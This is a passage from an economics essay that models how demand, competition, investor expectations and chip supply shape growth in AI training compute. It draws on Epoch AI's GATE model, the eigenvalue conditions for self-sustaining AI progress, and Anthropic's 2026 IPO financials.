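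In one simulation, a single developer raises its investment sharply in year five. The value of its rivals' models falls almost to zero by year ten, and the developer takes nearly the whole market. These results follow from assumed parameters, which the simulation doesn't test against real companies. So far the leading developers have stayed close together, which suggests that some force missing from the simulation, such as the rapid spread of ideas, helps laggards catch up.

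The investment formula can include rivalry without the rest of Zhang and Zhang's model. Suppose four identical developers share a market, and their combined revenue has an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to the effective compute each one uses. A developer that expands alone also takes customers from the other three, so the elasticity of its own revenue is higher, say 0.7. Each developer therefore spends 70% of its revenue on training compute instead of 40%, and ends up with about 2.5 times as much compute and 45% more revenue. None gains market share, and their profits fall by about a quarter.

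Tougher competition causes a jump in compute by raising the share of revenue that developers spend on it. Compute grows faster only while that share is rising. Once the share settles, compute grows at the same rate as before, because the growth formula holds for any constant share, whether it is 40% or 70%.

Faster depreciation, by contrast, reduces investment. A model that earns revenue for several years is worth its current annual revenue divided by the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. At an interest rate of 5%, raising depreciation from 23% to 37% cuts that value from 3.6 years of revenue to 2.4. If s is 0.4, the developer then buys about half as much compute. Competition therefore makes developers more afraid of falling behind but also shortens the life of their models, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

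### If models become interchangeable

Competition could also eliminate the revenue that pays for training. Suppose two developers sell equally good models, and serving a million tokens costs each $2. If one charges $10, the other can take its customers by charging $9, and they undercut each other until both charge $2. Their revenue then covers the cost of inference but leaves nothing for the next training run. Economists call this outcome the Bertrand paradox.

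Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI is unusually close to this textbook case. At least three companies have kept up with the frontier, and their models and costs are similar. Customers can compare models on hundreds of benchmarks, and routing software makes it easy to switch. Narayanan and Kapur also studied six older industries with expensive infrastructure and found that the companies that built it rarely kept much of the value. In the late 1990s, telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared.

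The argument that volume can't make up for thin margins starts from an estimate that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that in five years from a net margin of 5% would require annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP. This calculation is probably much too pessimistic. Accountants already subtract the cost of chips and buildings, spread over their useful lives, when they calculate net margin, so recovering the investment from that margin counts the cost twice. If infrastructure made up half of all costs, annual revenue of about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion would cover everything and leave a 5% margin.

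Prices fall further the more interchangeable customers think the models are. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the price includes a mark-up of 1 / (1 − share) in the paper's price units. The mark-up is 2 for a developer with half the market and 1.33 for one with a quarter. It never falls below 1, because each customer has some preference between models that is unrelated to price or capability. The price also includes a charge that rises steeply as data centres fill up. Narayanan and Kapur expect this kind of capacity shortage to be temporary.

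They also accept that developers haven't reached the Bertrand outcome yet, because large training runs still produce noticeably better models. A developer with a six-month lead can charge more during those months. Their prediction applies after progress slows, so it matters less for a three-year forecast than for a ten-year one, unless progress slows early.

Matsuoka expects the market to split before then. Frontier models would be sold at premium prices to the minority of customers who really need them, while cheap open models handle routine work. In his scenarios, the cost of a frontier training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of reproducing the previous frontier's capability falls towards $5 million. Developers could still profit from the expensive runs, but only a small part of the market would pay for them. He calculates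 that announced data centres can earn back their cost only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years and premium prices hold. These results depend heavily on his assumptions. If efficiency improves by 15% a year instead of 30%, demand only has to grow about 1.6-fold.

In the investment formula, commoditisation lowers V because less revenue is left after paying for inference. If V halves and s is 0.4, the developer buys 31% as much compute as it otherwise would. Spread evenly over three years, this reduction would slow the growth of training compute from fourfold to about 2.8-fold a year.

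Narayanan and Kapur think developers can avoid much of this loss by selling complete products and services. A company that has set up an AI agent to work with its documents, staff and procedures can't easily switch to a rival's. But a locked-in customer pays whether or not the next model is much better, so V rises while s falls. Developers could then become more profitable and still have less reason to increase training compute.

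Anthropic's customers show little sign of leaving so far. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models. High retention during a boom doesn't show whether those customers would stay if a rival offered an equally good model at half the price.

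### Investors and expected revenue

Developers have to buy compute before the model earns anything, so V in the formula is the market they expect. If s is 0.4, they buy almost twice as much compute when they expect a market 50% larger, and 38% less when they expect one 25% smaller. Few developers can pay for this compute out of past sales, so investors' expectations matter too. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect and much less on current revenue.

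Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 allow a rough check. The table combines figures from Financial Express with third-quarter figures from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The last column is revenue divided by operating costs. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs covered by revenue |
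|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | 7% |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | 97% |

The operating loss is more useful here than the net loss, which *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives in its headline as $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of the net loss was a non-cash charge for convertible notes and similar instruments, whose accounting value rose because Anthropic had become more valuable.

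Investors paid for most of Anthropic's work until 2025. By 2026, customers were paying for almost all of it. Expectations still mattered, because the largest purchases were yet to come. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate, but would be about a third of the annual rate if revenue tripled in that time.

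Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107 billion in November, so it could survive a year or two of disappointing sales. In the demand-side model, this means compute can keep growing for some time after users' spending slows, so a modeller who looks only at compute might not notice that demand has weakened.

We can add investors to the formula by letting the share of revenue that developers spend on compute vary. If that share is k and grows at g_k, then

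g_T = (g_V + s × g_A − g_p + g_k) / (1 − s)

With the baseline values, a 20% annual rise in k increases the growth of training compute from fourfold to 5.5-fold a year. If investors then lose confidence and k halves over two years, growth falls to about 2.3-fold a year. A forecaster who fits s to data from a period when k was rising, without accounting for that rise, would wrongly attribute growth caused by investors' enthusiasm to users' willingness to pay.

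Anthropic's own share hasn't been constant. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports spending of about $5 billion in the third quarter, which was about 30% of revenue. Revenue may have grown faster than the company's supply of chips. Both percentages include inference, so neither is an estimate of s, although 0.4 is between them.

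For companies with other large businesses, AI revenue may hardly limit spending. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, has told investors to expect capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Matsuoka. This forecast is also unaudited, and not all of the money goes to AI. The news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* adds that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

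Expectations can also change much faster than capability. According to the same report, some investors' valuation of Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above their offer price in November and ended the day 17% above it, after technology shares had fallen for weeks. A modeller can't predict such swings from users' demand, but the swings affect how cheaply a developer can raise money. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how developers' financing costs respond when capability improves, which would help modellers account for investors properly.

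The baseline can't continue indefinitely, even if investors stay confident. If Anthropic's run rate tripled every year, it would exceed today's world GDP within seven years. Long before that, users would run out of income to spend, so V would have to stop growing or s would have to fall. The illustration is therefore usable for a few years at most.

### How demand steers research

So far, we have assumed that demand affects how much compute developers buy, while algorithms improve at a fixed rate. But demand may also affect which inventions people look for. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler compared American patents with investment in industries such as railways. Patenting tended to rise after investment did, and industries that bought more equipment also attracted more inventions for it. He concluded that inventors largely respond to demand.

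His evidence leaves open whether causation also ran the other way, since a good invention can lead companies to invest. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. New drugs couldn't have caused this shift, because it resulted from births decades earlier. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market led to roughly 4% more new drugs, excluding generic copies.

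David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg argued in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979) that many studies confused demand with need. People have always needed cures for diseases that nobody could treat, so need alone can't explain why a cure arrives when it does. They also objected that sales can grow because an invention has made a product better or cheaper, even if the demand curve hasn't moved. To show that demand caused an invention, a researcher has to separate a shift in demand from the effects of new technology, a difficulty that also applies to the growth of AI use.

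Economists call research that follows profitable opportunities directed technical change. In AI, the clearest candidate is the group of algorithms that save the most compute in large training runs. Researchers may have found them because developers were already scaling up. In support of this idea, Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody has designed an AI system that would be extraordinarily capable but need far more compute than anyone has. They argue that a developer without the compute has no reason to look for such a design and couldn't test it if it found one.

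If this is right, g_A in the investment formula depends partly on how fast developers expect their compute to grow. Alternatively, the best algorithms may need scale no matter what researchers look for.

The memory shortage could eventually provide a test, especially if it lasts until 2030. Matsuoka describes rapid progress in compressing the working memory that holds the text a model has already processed, just as memory chips have become very expensive. High prices may have encouraged this work, but the timing alone isn't proof. He also notes that this kind of compression is already close to its theoretical limit, beyond which no amount of demand will produce further savings.

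## Joining demand and production in one model

The investment formula links demand and production, because users' spending pays for compute and compute raises capability. But the modeller still has to provide the price of chips and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, calculates both, along with investment, automation and output.

### From spending to effective compute

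*GATE* models a planner who divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, AI chips, research on chips, and research on algorithms. The last three raise effective compute, which in this model covers inference as well as training.

Both kinds of research follow the idea production function from the production side, with spending in place of researchers:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

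One equation gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and another gives the growth rate of hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. Epoch AI multiplies each growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a physical limit. If the limit is 10,000 times today's efficiency, a 100-fold improvement reduces the factor to one half.

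Better algorithms make every existing chip more productive, while better chip designs only help new chips. Old chips lose about 30% of their capacity a year through failures and obsolescence. Effective compute therefore grows at the rate

g_A + (new compute bought in a year / existing compute) − 0.30

If algorithms improve at 1.10 a year and the planner buys as much new compute as already exists, the growth rate is 1.80, or about sixfold a year.

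Buying that quickly is expensive, because suppliers can't expand overnight. If x is the year's purchases divided by the existing stock, the planner pays the normal price multiplied by

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The parameters a and χ determine how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With illustrative values of 1 for a and 3 for χ, buying as much compute as already exists raises the price per unit to 2.3 times the normal level, and buying three times as much raises it to seven times. This rising price stops the planner from building all the data centres at once.

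### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner then splits effective compute between training and inference. Training determines which tasks AI can do. If E is the effective compute in the largest training run, the share of tasks AI can do is

f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log E − log E₀) / (log E₁ − log E₀)

Here f₀ is the initial share, E₀ is the compute at which the share begins to rise, and E₁ is the compute needed to automate everything. Suppose f₀ is 10%, E₀ is 10²⁸ operations and E₁ is 10³⁶. A run of 10³² operations is halfway on the logarithmic scale, so AI can do 55% of tasks. Each further tenfold increase in compute adds about 11 percentage points.

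Epoch AI sets f₀ so that the planner initially spends the same share of GDP on compute as the world actually does. The distance from E₀ to E₁, eight powers of ten in this example, is called the FLOP gap, a concept from Davidson's 2023 report.

Inference compute determines how much of each automated task gets done. *GATE* measures this in "digital workers", the number of people who would be needed to do the same work. A model can do tasks slightly beyond its training if it uses extra inference. At one plausible setting, a task that requires a training run three times the size of the largest so far takes nine times the usual inference. A larger training run therefore makes new tasks possible and reduces the inference needed for the hardest tasks already automated, but it leaves less compute for digital workers in the meantime.

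### From automated tasks to output

Output depends on labour, capital and a fixed resource such as land:

Y = constant × (combined labour tasks)^(1−α−μ) × capital^α × land^μ

People or digital workers can do an automated task, but only people can do other tasks. Epoch AI assumes that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the tasks that AI can't do limit how much the automated ones can add to output.

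Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantities. The combined labour input rises fourfold if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, but only doubles if they can't. When AI can do 90% of tasks, the increases are 100-fold and tenfold. *GATE* offers only these two extremes, and its default, that everyone moves immediately, favours rapid growth.

Once AI can do every task, the planner can expand the labour supply by buying chips. If output doesn't depend on land, doubling compute and capital doubles output, and growth settles at a high but steady rate. If the exponent on land is 0.1, doubling everything else raises output only 1.87-fold. Growth levels off because the planner accumulates machines while the constant representing all other technology stays fixed.

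### Where demand enters

The planner chooses the path that maximises the total value of

e^(−(β − n) × t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

added up over all future time t. Consumption per person is c, population grows at rate n, β measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In models of this kind, the planner keeps investing until the return falls to β + η × the growth rate of consumption per person (c). With β at 2% and η at 1, an investment has to return 4% a year if c is growing at 2%. If AI makes c grow at 30%, the investment has to return 32%, because people will soon be so rich that an extra dollar will mean little to them. Expecting rapid growth therefore raises the return on chips but also the return the planner requires.

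Demand enters *GATE* through investment, which depends on households' willingness to wait for future consumption and on the extra output from another chip. *GATE* has no price for AI services, and no user chooses between a leading model and a cheap one. It also leaves out the success rates and checking costs that determined what the firm in the three-task example would buy, since AI either can or can't do a task. All output is one good, so nobody can have enough of one product and want more of another.

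The planner also counts the whole value of AI to households instead of developers' revenue, so *GATE* could forecast too much investment. Epoch AI recognises this problem for research, which often benefits firms that didn't pay for it. An optional setting makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, and the planner never learns from the mistake. (The printed formula for this setting seems to omit a division. When λ is below 1, it would raise the perceived return instead of lowering it.)

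Rivalry between developers could push investment the other way. Epoch AI acknowledges that a planner model leaves out this kind of strategic behaviour, so such a model can't show which of the two errors is larger.

### GATE's results and its most sensitive assumptions

Epoch AI built *GATE* as an interactive simulator. Users can set each parameter or choose a preset, such as the median or the 5th or 95th percentile of published estimates. In the model's basic pattern, automation raises output, some of the extra output is invested in more compute, and growth speeds up as AI takes over more tasks.

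The 30 percentage points of extra annual growth in Cunningham's collection therefore depend on the choice of settings. That figure is also far above what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected, even if AI progressed rapidly.

One reason for the gap is that *GATE* assumes some amount of compute will automate every task. Another option lets the planner doubt this. For example, a planner who sees a 50% chance that automation will stall at 40% of tasks would invest more cautiously until a training run passed that point. These doubts are always wrong in the model, because Epoch AI still assumes that full automation eventually arrives.

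Epoch AI lists the compute needed for automation, the cost of expanding the chip stock quickly and the underestimated returns to research among its most uncertain inputs. Changing the compute needed for automation can move a forecast by years. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the production-side example at the start, raising E₁ a thousandfold delays full automation by 2.8 years. The delay would probably be longer in the full model, since a more distant reward gives the planner less reason to invest now. Halving the FLOP gap from eight powers of ten to four, with E₁ unchanged, makes automation start later but take 3.7 years instead of 7.4.

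Some of the omissions that Epoch AI acknowledges make the model too optimistic. It leaves out data shortages and treats physical work like mental work, although AI has progressed more slowly at physical work. Its measure of effective compute also does not account for steps that must happen in sequence. A study cited in *GATE* found that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Reaching 10³⁶ effective operations within that limit would require algorithms to become at least 100,000 times more efficient.

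The constant technology term has the opposite effect, because it excludes AI that discovers better materials or production methods. Epoch AI left this out partly because including it could make growth infinite, which would make the planner's problem very hard to solve. The model also produces no wages, interest rates or prices, so researchers can't check it against financial markets.

The treatment of research may matter more for a forecast of the next few years. Research spending in *GATE* buys part of general output, so AI makes research cheaper only as fast as it makes everything else cheaper. The model therefore cannot directly represent AI that greatly speeds up work inside AI companies while GDP barely changes.

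### Several sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. In the model, automated research can overcome diminishing returns because progress in one sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

Suppose there are only two sectors, algorithms and chips. Better algorithms help engineers design chips, and better chips let researchers run more experiments. These invented figures show how much a 1% improvement in each technology raises the amount of progress made per year:

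| A 1% improvement in | Yearly progress in algorithms | Yearly progress in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Chips | +0.6% | +0.7% |

For a technology to keep growing at the same percentage rate, yearly progress has to rise by 1% whenever the technology improves by 1%. Neither sector meets this condition alone, since yearly progress rises by only 0.8% for algorithms and 0.7% for chips.

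Now suppose algorithms improve by 2% and chips by 1%. Yearly progress in algorithms rises by 2 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2%, and yearly progress in chips rises by 2 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1%. Each increase is 1.1 times the original improvement. When a table like this one multiplies every change in a set by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue of the table. The largest eigenvalue is called the dominant eigenvalue.

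Cunningham and colleagues take from Davidson and colleagues the general condition that acceleration is self-sustaining when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In the example, the eigenvalue is 1.1, so the two sectors together accelerate. Without the links between them it would be 0.8, so neither sector could do so alone.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. But the simulation starts from fully automated software research, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. Ord's objection to infinite growth also applies, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

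Even 5% automation elsewhere could matter so much because Cunningham and colleagues assume that the return to research is 1, which puts the research loop exactly at its threshold. A little help from other sectors would then push it over. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of full automation, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If 1% more efficiency means 1% more researchers, the strength of the loop equals the return to research. This calculation treats extra AI researchers as equally useful however many there are, but doubling their number can't halve the time needed for experiments that have to follow one another.

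Trammell and Korinek's literature review also finds that automating research might not be enough by itself to raise growth dramatically. Growth would rise dramatically under a wide range of assumptions if machines could do all the work of producing goods, including more machines. Automating research would speed up that rise.

### The three-part condition

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to AI development and simplify it to a sum of three loops. Leaving out data, and writing v for the percentage rise in revenue from a 1% rise in capability, the loops are:

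- Research: return to research × u × 6.5
- Revenue to training compute: v × 6.5
- Revenue to research compute: return to research × v × 6.5 × compute's share of research spending

As before, u is the response of research effort to capability, and 6.5 is the response of capability to either algorithms or training compute. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the sum is above 1. The sum passes 1 exactly when the dominant eigenvalue does, but the two differ at other values.

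The first loop is the one from the section on AI's contribution to research. In the second, a better AI model earns more revenue, which buys more training compute and produces a still better model. This loop would work even if AI contributed nothing to research. In the third, revenue buys compute for experiments and AI researchers, and these improve algorithms. The joint model also determines the number of chips, so "self-sustaining" no longer means that this number stays fixed.

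The condition can describe the whole economy or a single developer, depending on whether the money is GDP or revenue, and the two results differ enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. If AI improves by 15 ECI points a year, that 0.8% gain corresponds to 45 points, so the second loop is 6.5 × ln 1.008 / 45, or about 0.001. On this evidence, the economy-wide loop is negligible today, though the executives may be underestimating AI.

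Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, v is ln 3 / 15 = 0.073 and the second loop is 0.073 × 6.5 = 0.48. If revenue rose tenfold for the same 15 points, the loop would be about 1.0, and Anthropic's annual revenue growth has recently been faster than that.

The research loop is 0.56, as calculated earlier. The third loop also needs compute's share of research spending. With an assumed share of one half, the results are:

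| Revenue growth per 15 ECI points | Research | Revenue to training compute | Revenue to research compute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| 10-fold | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.06 |

These sums are only arithmetic and do not establish that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues did not calculate them, and they list estimating this condition as future work. The table shows that a research loop well below 1 could be enough for self-sustaining progress if revenue responded strongly to better models. But there are several reasons to think the sums are too high.

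### Why the sums are probably too high

Revenue also grows because more people learn to use AI. If it would have grown 1.5-fold with unchanged models, better models account for only a doubling, and the first row applies instead of the middle one. The second loop equals the exponent s in the investment formula, which is the elasticity of revenue to effective compute. The baseline there was 0.4, lower than 0.48 partly because some of the growth was attributed to a larger market. For a single company, customers won from rivals inflate the estimated elasticity further.

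The condition also assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% more new compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that one growing firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price. If all developers try to do this at once, the price rises. Local opposition also limits the supply of data centres, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. If 1% more revenue led to only 0.5% more new compute, the second and third loops would halve, and the sum in the middle row would fall from 1.28 to 0.92.

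*GATE* includes a shortage of this kind, but it eases over time because costs depend on purchases relative to the existing stock of chips. As the stock grows, the same order becomes cheaper. The shortage therefore slows acceleration without permanently capping the number of chips. A lasting shortage of electricity or memory would be more restrictive.

Even at constant chip prices, compute may not stay proportional to revenue, because the share of revenue that developers spend on compute can change, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

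The tenfold row is also close to the limit of the three-part formula, which is valid only if the second loop is below 1. At 15 points the loop is 0.998, and if the same revenue growth came with only 14 points, it would be 1.07. Revenue growth could then accelerate compute without help from research, and the sum would no longer be the right test. The investment formula also stops being valid when the loop reaches 1.

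The sum also depends on other uncertain inputs. If AI doubled engineers' productivity over the 16 ECI points instead of quadrupling it, the research loop would be 0.28 and the middle sum about 1.0. Correcting the slope from 6.5 to 5, and adjusting the estimate of algorithmic progress to match, lowers the middle sum to about 1.1. Leaving out data makes the sum too low, because some revenue buys training data. The research loop may also be getting stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

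Using one measure of capability for all three loops also hides the difference between narrow and broad capability. If developers make progress mainly on narrow research tasks, the first loop can strengthen while the other two weaken.

A sum above 1 also doesn't show how soon any acceleration would be noticeable. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than the research loop. A developer can start using a better algorithm within weeks, but more revenue has to turn into chips, data centres and a new training run before it improves a model. *GATE* cites a study finding that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. If higher revenue in the first year of a three-year forecast led a manufacturer to build one, its chips would arrive in the third year at the earliest.

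## Running the same change through both models

The basic production-side model and the investment formula can give the same baseline forecast of about 16 ECI points a year. In this baseline, the market grows at 0.10 a year, algorithmic efficiency triples, compute gets 26% cheaper and training compute grows about fourfold. The forecasts differ when one of these assumptions changes.

The table changes one thing at a time. The production-side model keeps training compute growing fourfold unless the change is to compute, while the demand-side model recalculates how much compute developers buy.

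| Change from the baseline | Production-side model, ECI points a year | Demand-side model, ECI points a year | Annual change in training compute, demand-side | Annual change in compute price, demand-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 4.1-fold rise | −26% |
| Market growth falls from 0.10 to −0.30 | 16 | 12 | 2.1-fold rise | −26% |
| Algorithms improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 21 | 24 | 6.4-fold rise | −26% |
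| Users want only a fixed capability | 16 | 0 | Falls by two-thirds | −26% |
| Chip supply grows only 2-fold a year, but the demand-side model has no supply limit | 12 | 16 | 4.1-fold rise | −26% |
| Chip supply grows only 2-fold a year, and the demand-side model includes the limit | 12 | 12 | 2-fold rise | +13% |
| Developers pause training by choice | 16 | 16 | 4.1-fold rise | −26% |

### Slower market growth

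At a growth rate of −0.30, the market term V shrinks by 26% a year, perhaps because competition pushes down prices or few firms are left to adopt AI. Revenue still grows about 1.5-fold a year because better models earn more. But each year developers buy only 2.1 times as much training compute as the year before, and capability grows by 12 points instead of 16. After three years, capability is 13 points lower than it would have been without the change.

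The production-side model has no term for the market, so its forecast stays at 16. A modeller who expects weak sales can lower compute growth by hand, but can't use the model to work out by how much.

The demand-side model has the opposite fault, because it assumes developers adjust immediately, despite their long-term commitments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and must pay minimum amounts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their chips. Its contract with SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, is more flexible, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. If the market weakened that spring, Anthropic could drop this contract by the summer, but most of its other compute would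 keep arriving.

Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, then to about $17 billion in the third. It raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is close to saturation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead attributes much of the slowdown to stronger competing models. If he is right, customers moved between developers and the total market may not have weakened. The third-quarter pace still amounts to more than fourfold growth a year, faster than the threefold growth in the baseline.

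### Faster algorithms

In the production-side model, if algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, g_A rises from 1.10 to 1.79. With compute growth held fixed, the extra 0.69 adds 4.5 points a year, for a total of about 21.

In the demand-side model, better algorithms also make each chip more valuable to developers. Training compute then grows 6.4-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, which adds another 3 points and brings the total to about 24. Spending on compute grows almost fivefold a year instead of threefold.

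This applies only if algorithmic progress actually speeds up. A higher estimate of past progress would require a lower slope, and the forecast would hardly change.

In early 2025, people argued publicly about whether better algorithms lead developers to buy more chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier model V3. V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1-405B, although DeepSeek had trained it with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Many commentators concluded that developers would need fewer chips.

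In an essay on the episode, Epoch AI argued that spending on compute would rise for two reasons. Under the performance effect, better algorithms increase what a developer gains from a large training run. DeepSeek's main innovations were likely to work at large scale too, so leading developers could use them in their own biggest runs. Under the substitution effect, cheaper and better AI can replace other inputs, such as human labour, so customers spend more on AI in total. The investment formula assumes both effects.

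Spending did rise afterwards. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of total growth. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

So the commentators who expected a fall were wrong about the following year and a half. But the rise is weaker evidence for the two effects, because wider adoption and investors' enthusiasm could have raised spending anyway. The same problem affects Epoch AI's claim that a decade of rising investment "directly contradict[s]" the opposite view.

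### A saturated market

Epoch AI also described a case in which the commentators would be right. Suppose users are satisfied with a certain capability and will pay nothing for more. Revenue then depends on effective compute only up to a ceiling, E*:

revenue = V × min(A × T, E*)^s

A developer that trains a new model each year needs only enough compute to reach the ceiling, so its training compute is T = E* / A. When A triples, T falls to a third. Compute also gets 26% cheaper each year, so spending on training falls by about 75% a year. A developer could save even more by keeping its old model. The production-side model still forecasts 16 points a year.

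Something similar happened to ordinary computers. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computing rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. It then declined, and Epoch AI put it at about 0.6% in 2025. This may be because most people who wanted a computer already had one, and a second was worth much less to them.

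Epoch AI expects demand for AI to avoid saturation if AI can replace workers in many jobs. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, so if spending on compute reached the same share, it would be 100 times as large as in 2025. That argument depends on AI becoming much more capable. Demand from a user who only needs emails sorted may already be close to its limit, and total spending could keep rising while parts of the market are saturated.

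A shortage of data could reduce spending in the same way, even if users wanted more capability. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, a larger model is better only if the developer also has more data to train it on. If the developer runs out of data, it stops making the model larger, so chips that are twice as efficient halve the cost of training. If data are plentiful, the developer uses better chips to train a larger model and usually spends more.

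The paper finds that the actual growth in training spending doesn't fit the case where data have run out. It fits the other case only if the price users will pay rises almost in proportion to model quality. If returns diminish faster than that, developers are already spending more than would maximise their profits. The calculation assumes a developer with no competitors, so competition could explain some of the excess.

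### A limit on chip supply

If chip makers can supply only enough chips for training compute to double each year, the production-side modeller lowers g_T from 1.40 to 0.69, and the forecast falls to 6.5 × (0.69 + 1.10), or about 12 points a year. The true figure could be even lower, because slower growth in compute may also slow algorithmic progress.

The demand-side model misses the shortage if the modeller leaves the price of compute unchanged. It calculates that developers want four times as much compute each year and assumes that they get it. To include the limit, the modeller has to find the price at which developers want only as much as suppliers can deliver. Rearranging the investment formula gives

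g_p = g_V + s × g_A − (1 − s) × g_T

With g_T at 0.69, this is 0.10 + 0.44 − 0.42 = 0.12. The price of compute therefore rises about 13% a year instead of falling 26%, and after three years it is more than three times what it would have been in the baseline.

A chip shortage and a weak market both reduce the forecast to about 12 points, so a forecaster can't tell from capability alone which has happened. The price of compute distinguishes the two, because it rises if chips are scarce and keeps falling if customers lose interest.

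In May 2026, Epoch AI predicted a shortage of capacity to run AI models. It calculated how many tokens per second the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, could produce when running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, because they have to process and repeatedly reread much more text. This capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices, which was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, was growing about tenfold.

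The tenfold figure comes from tokens that companies actually processed, so the supply of those tokens must have grown tenfold too. More efficient models, and perhaps a shift to smaller ones, presumably made up the difference between 3.4 and ten. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that demand for large models was growing tenfold, a weakness that Epoch AI partly acknowledges. Epoch AI expected large models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

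Rents for AI chips had already started to rise, and rose much further later in the year. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and between $2 and $3 by August. The newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 over the same months. By late October, rents had risen 35% since January for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52.

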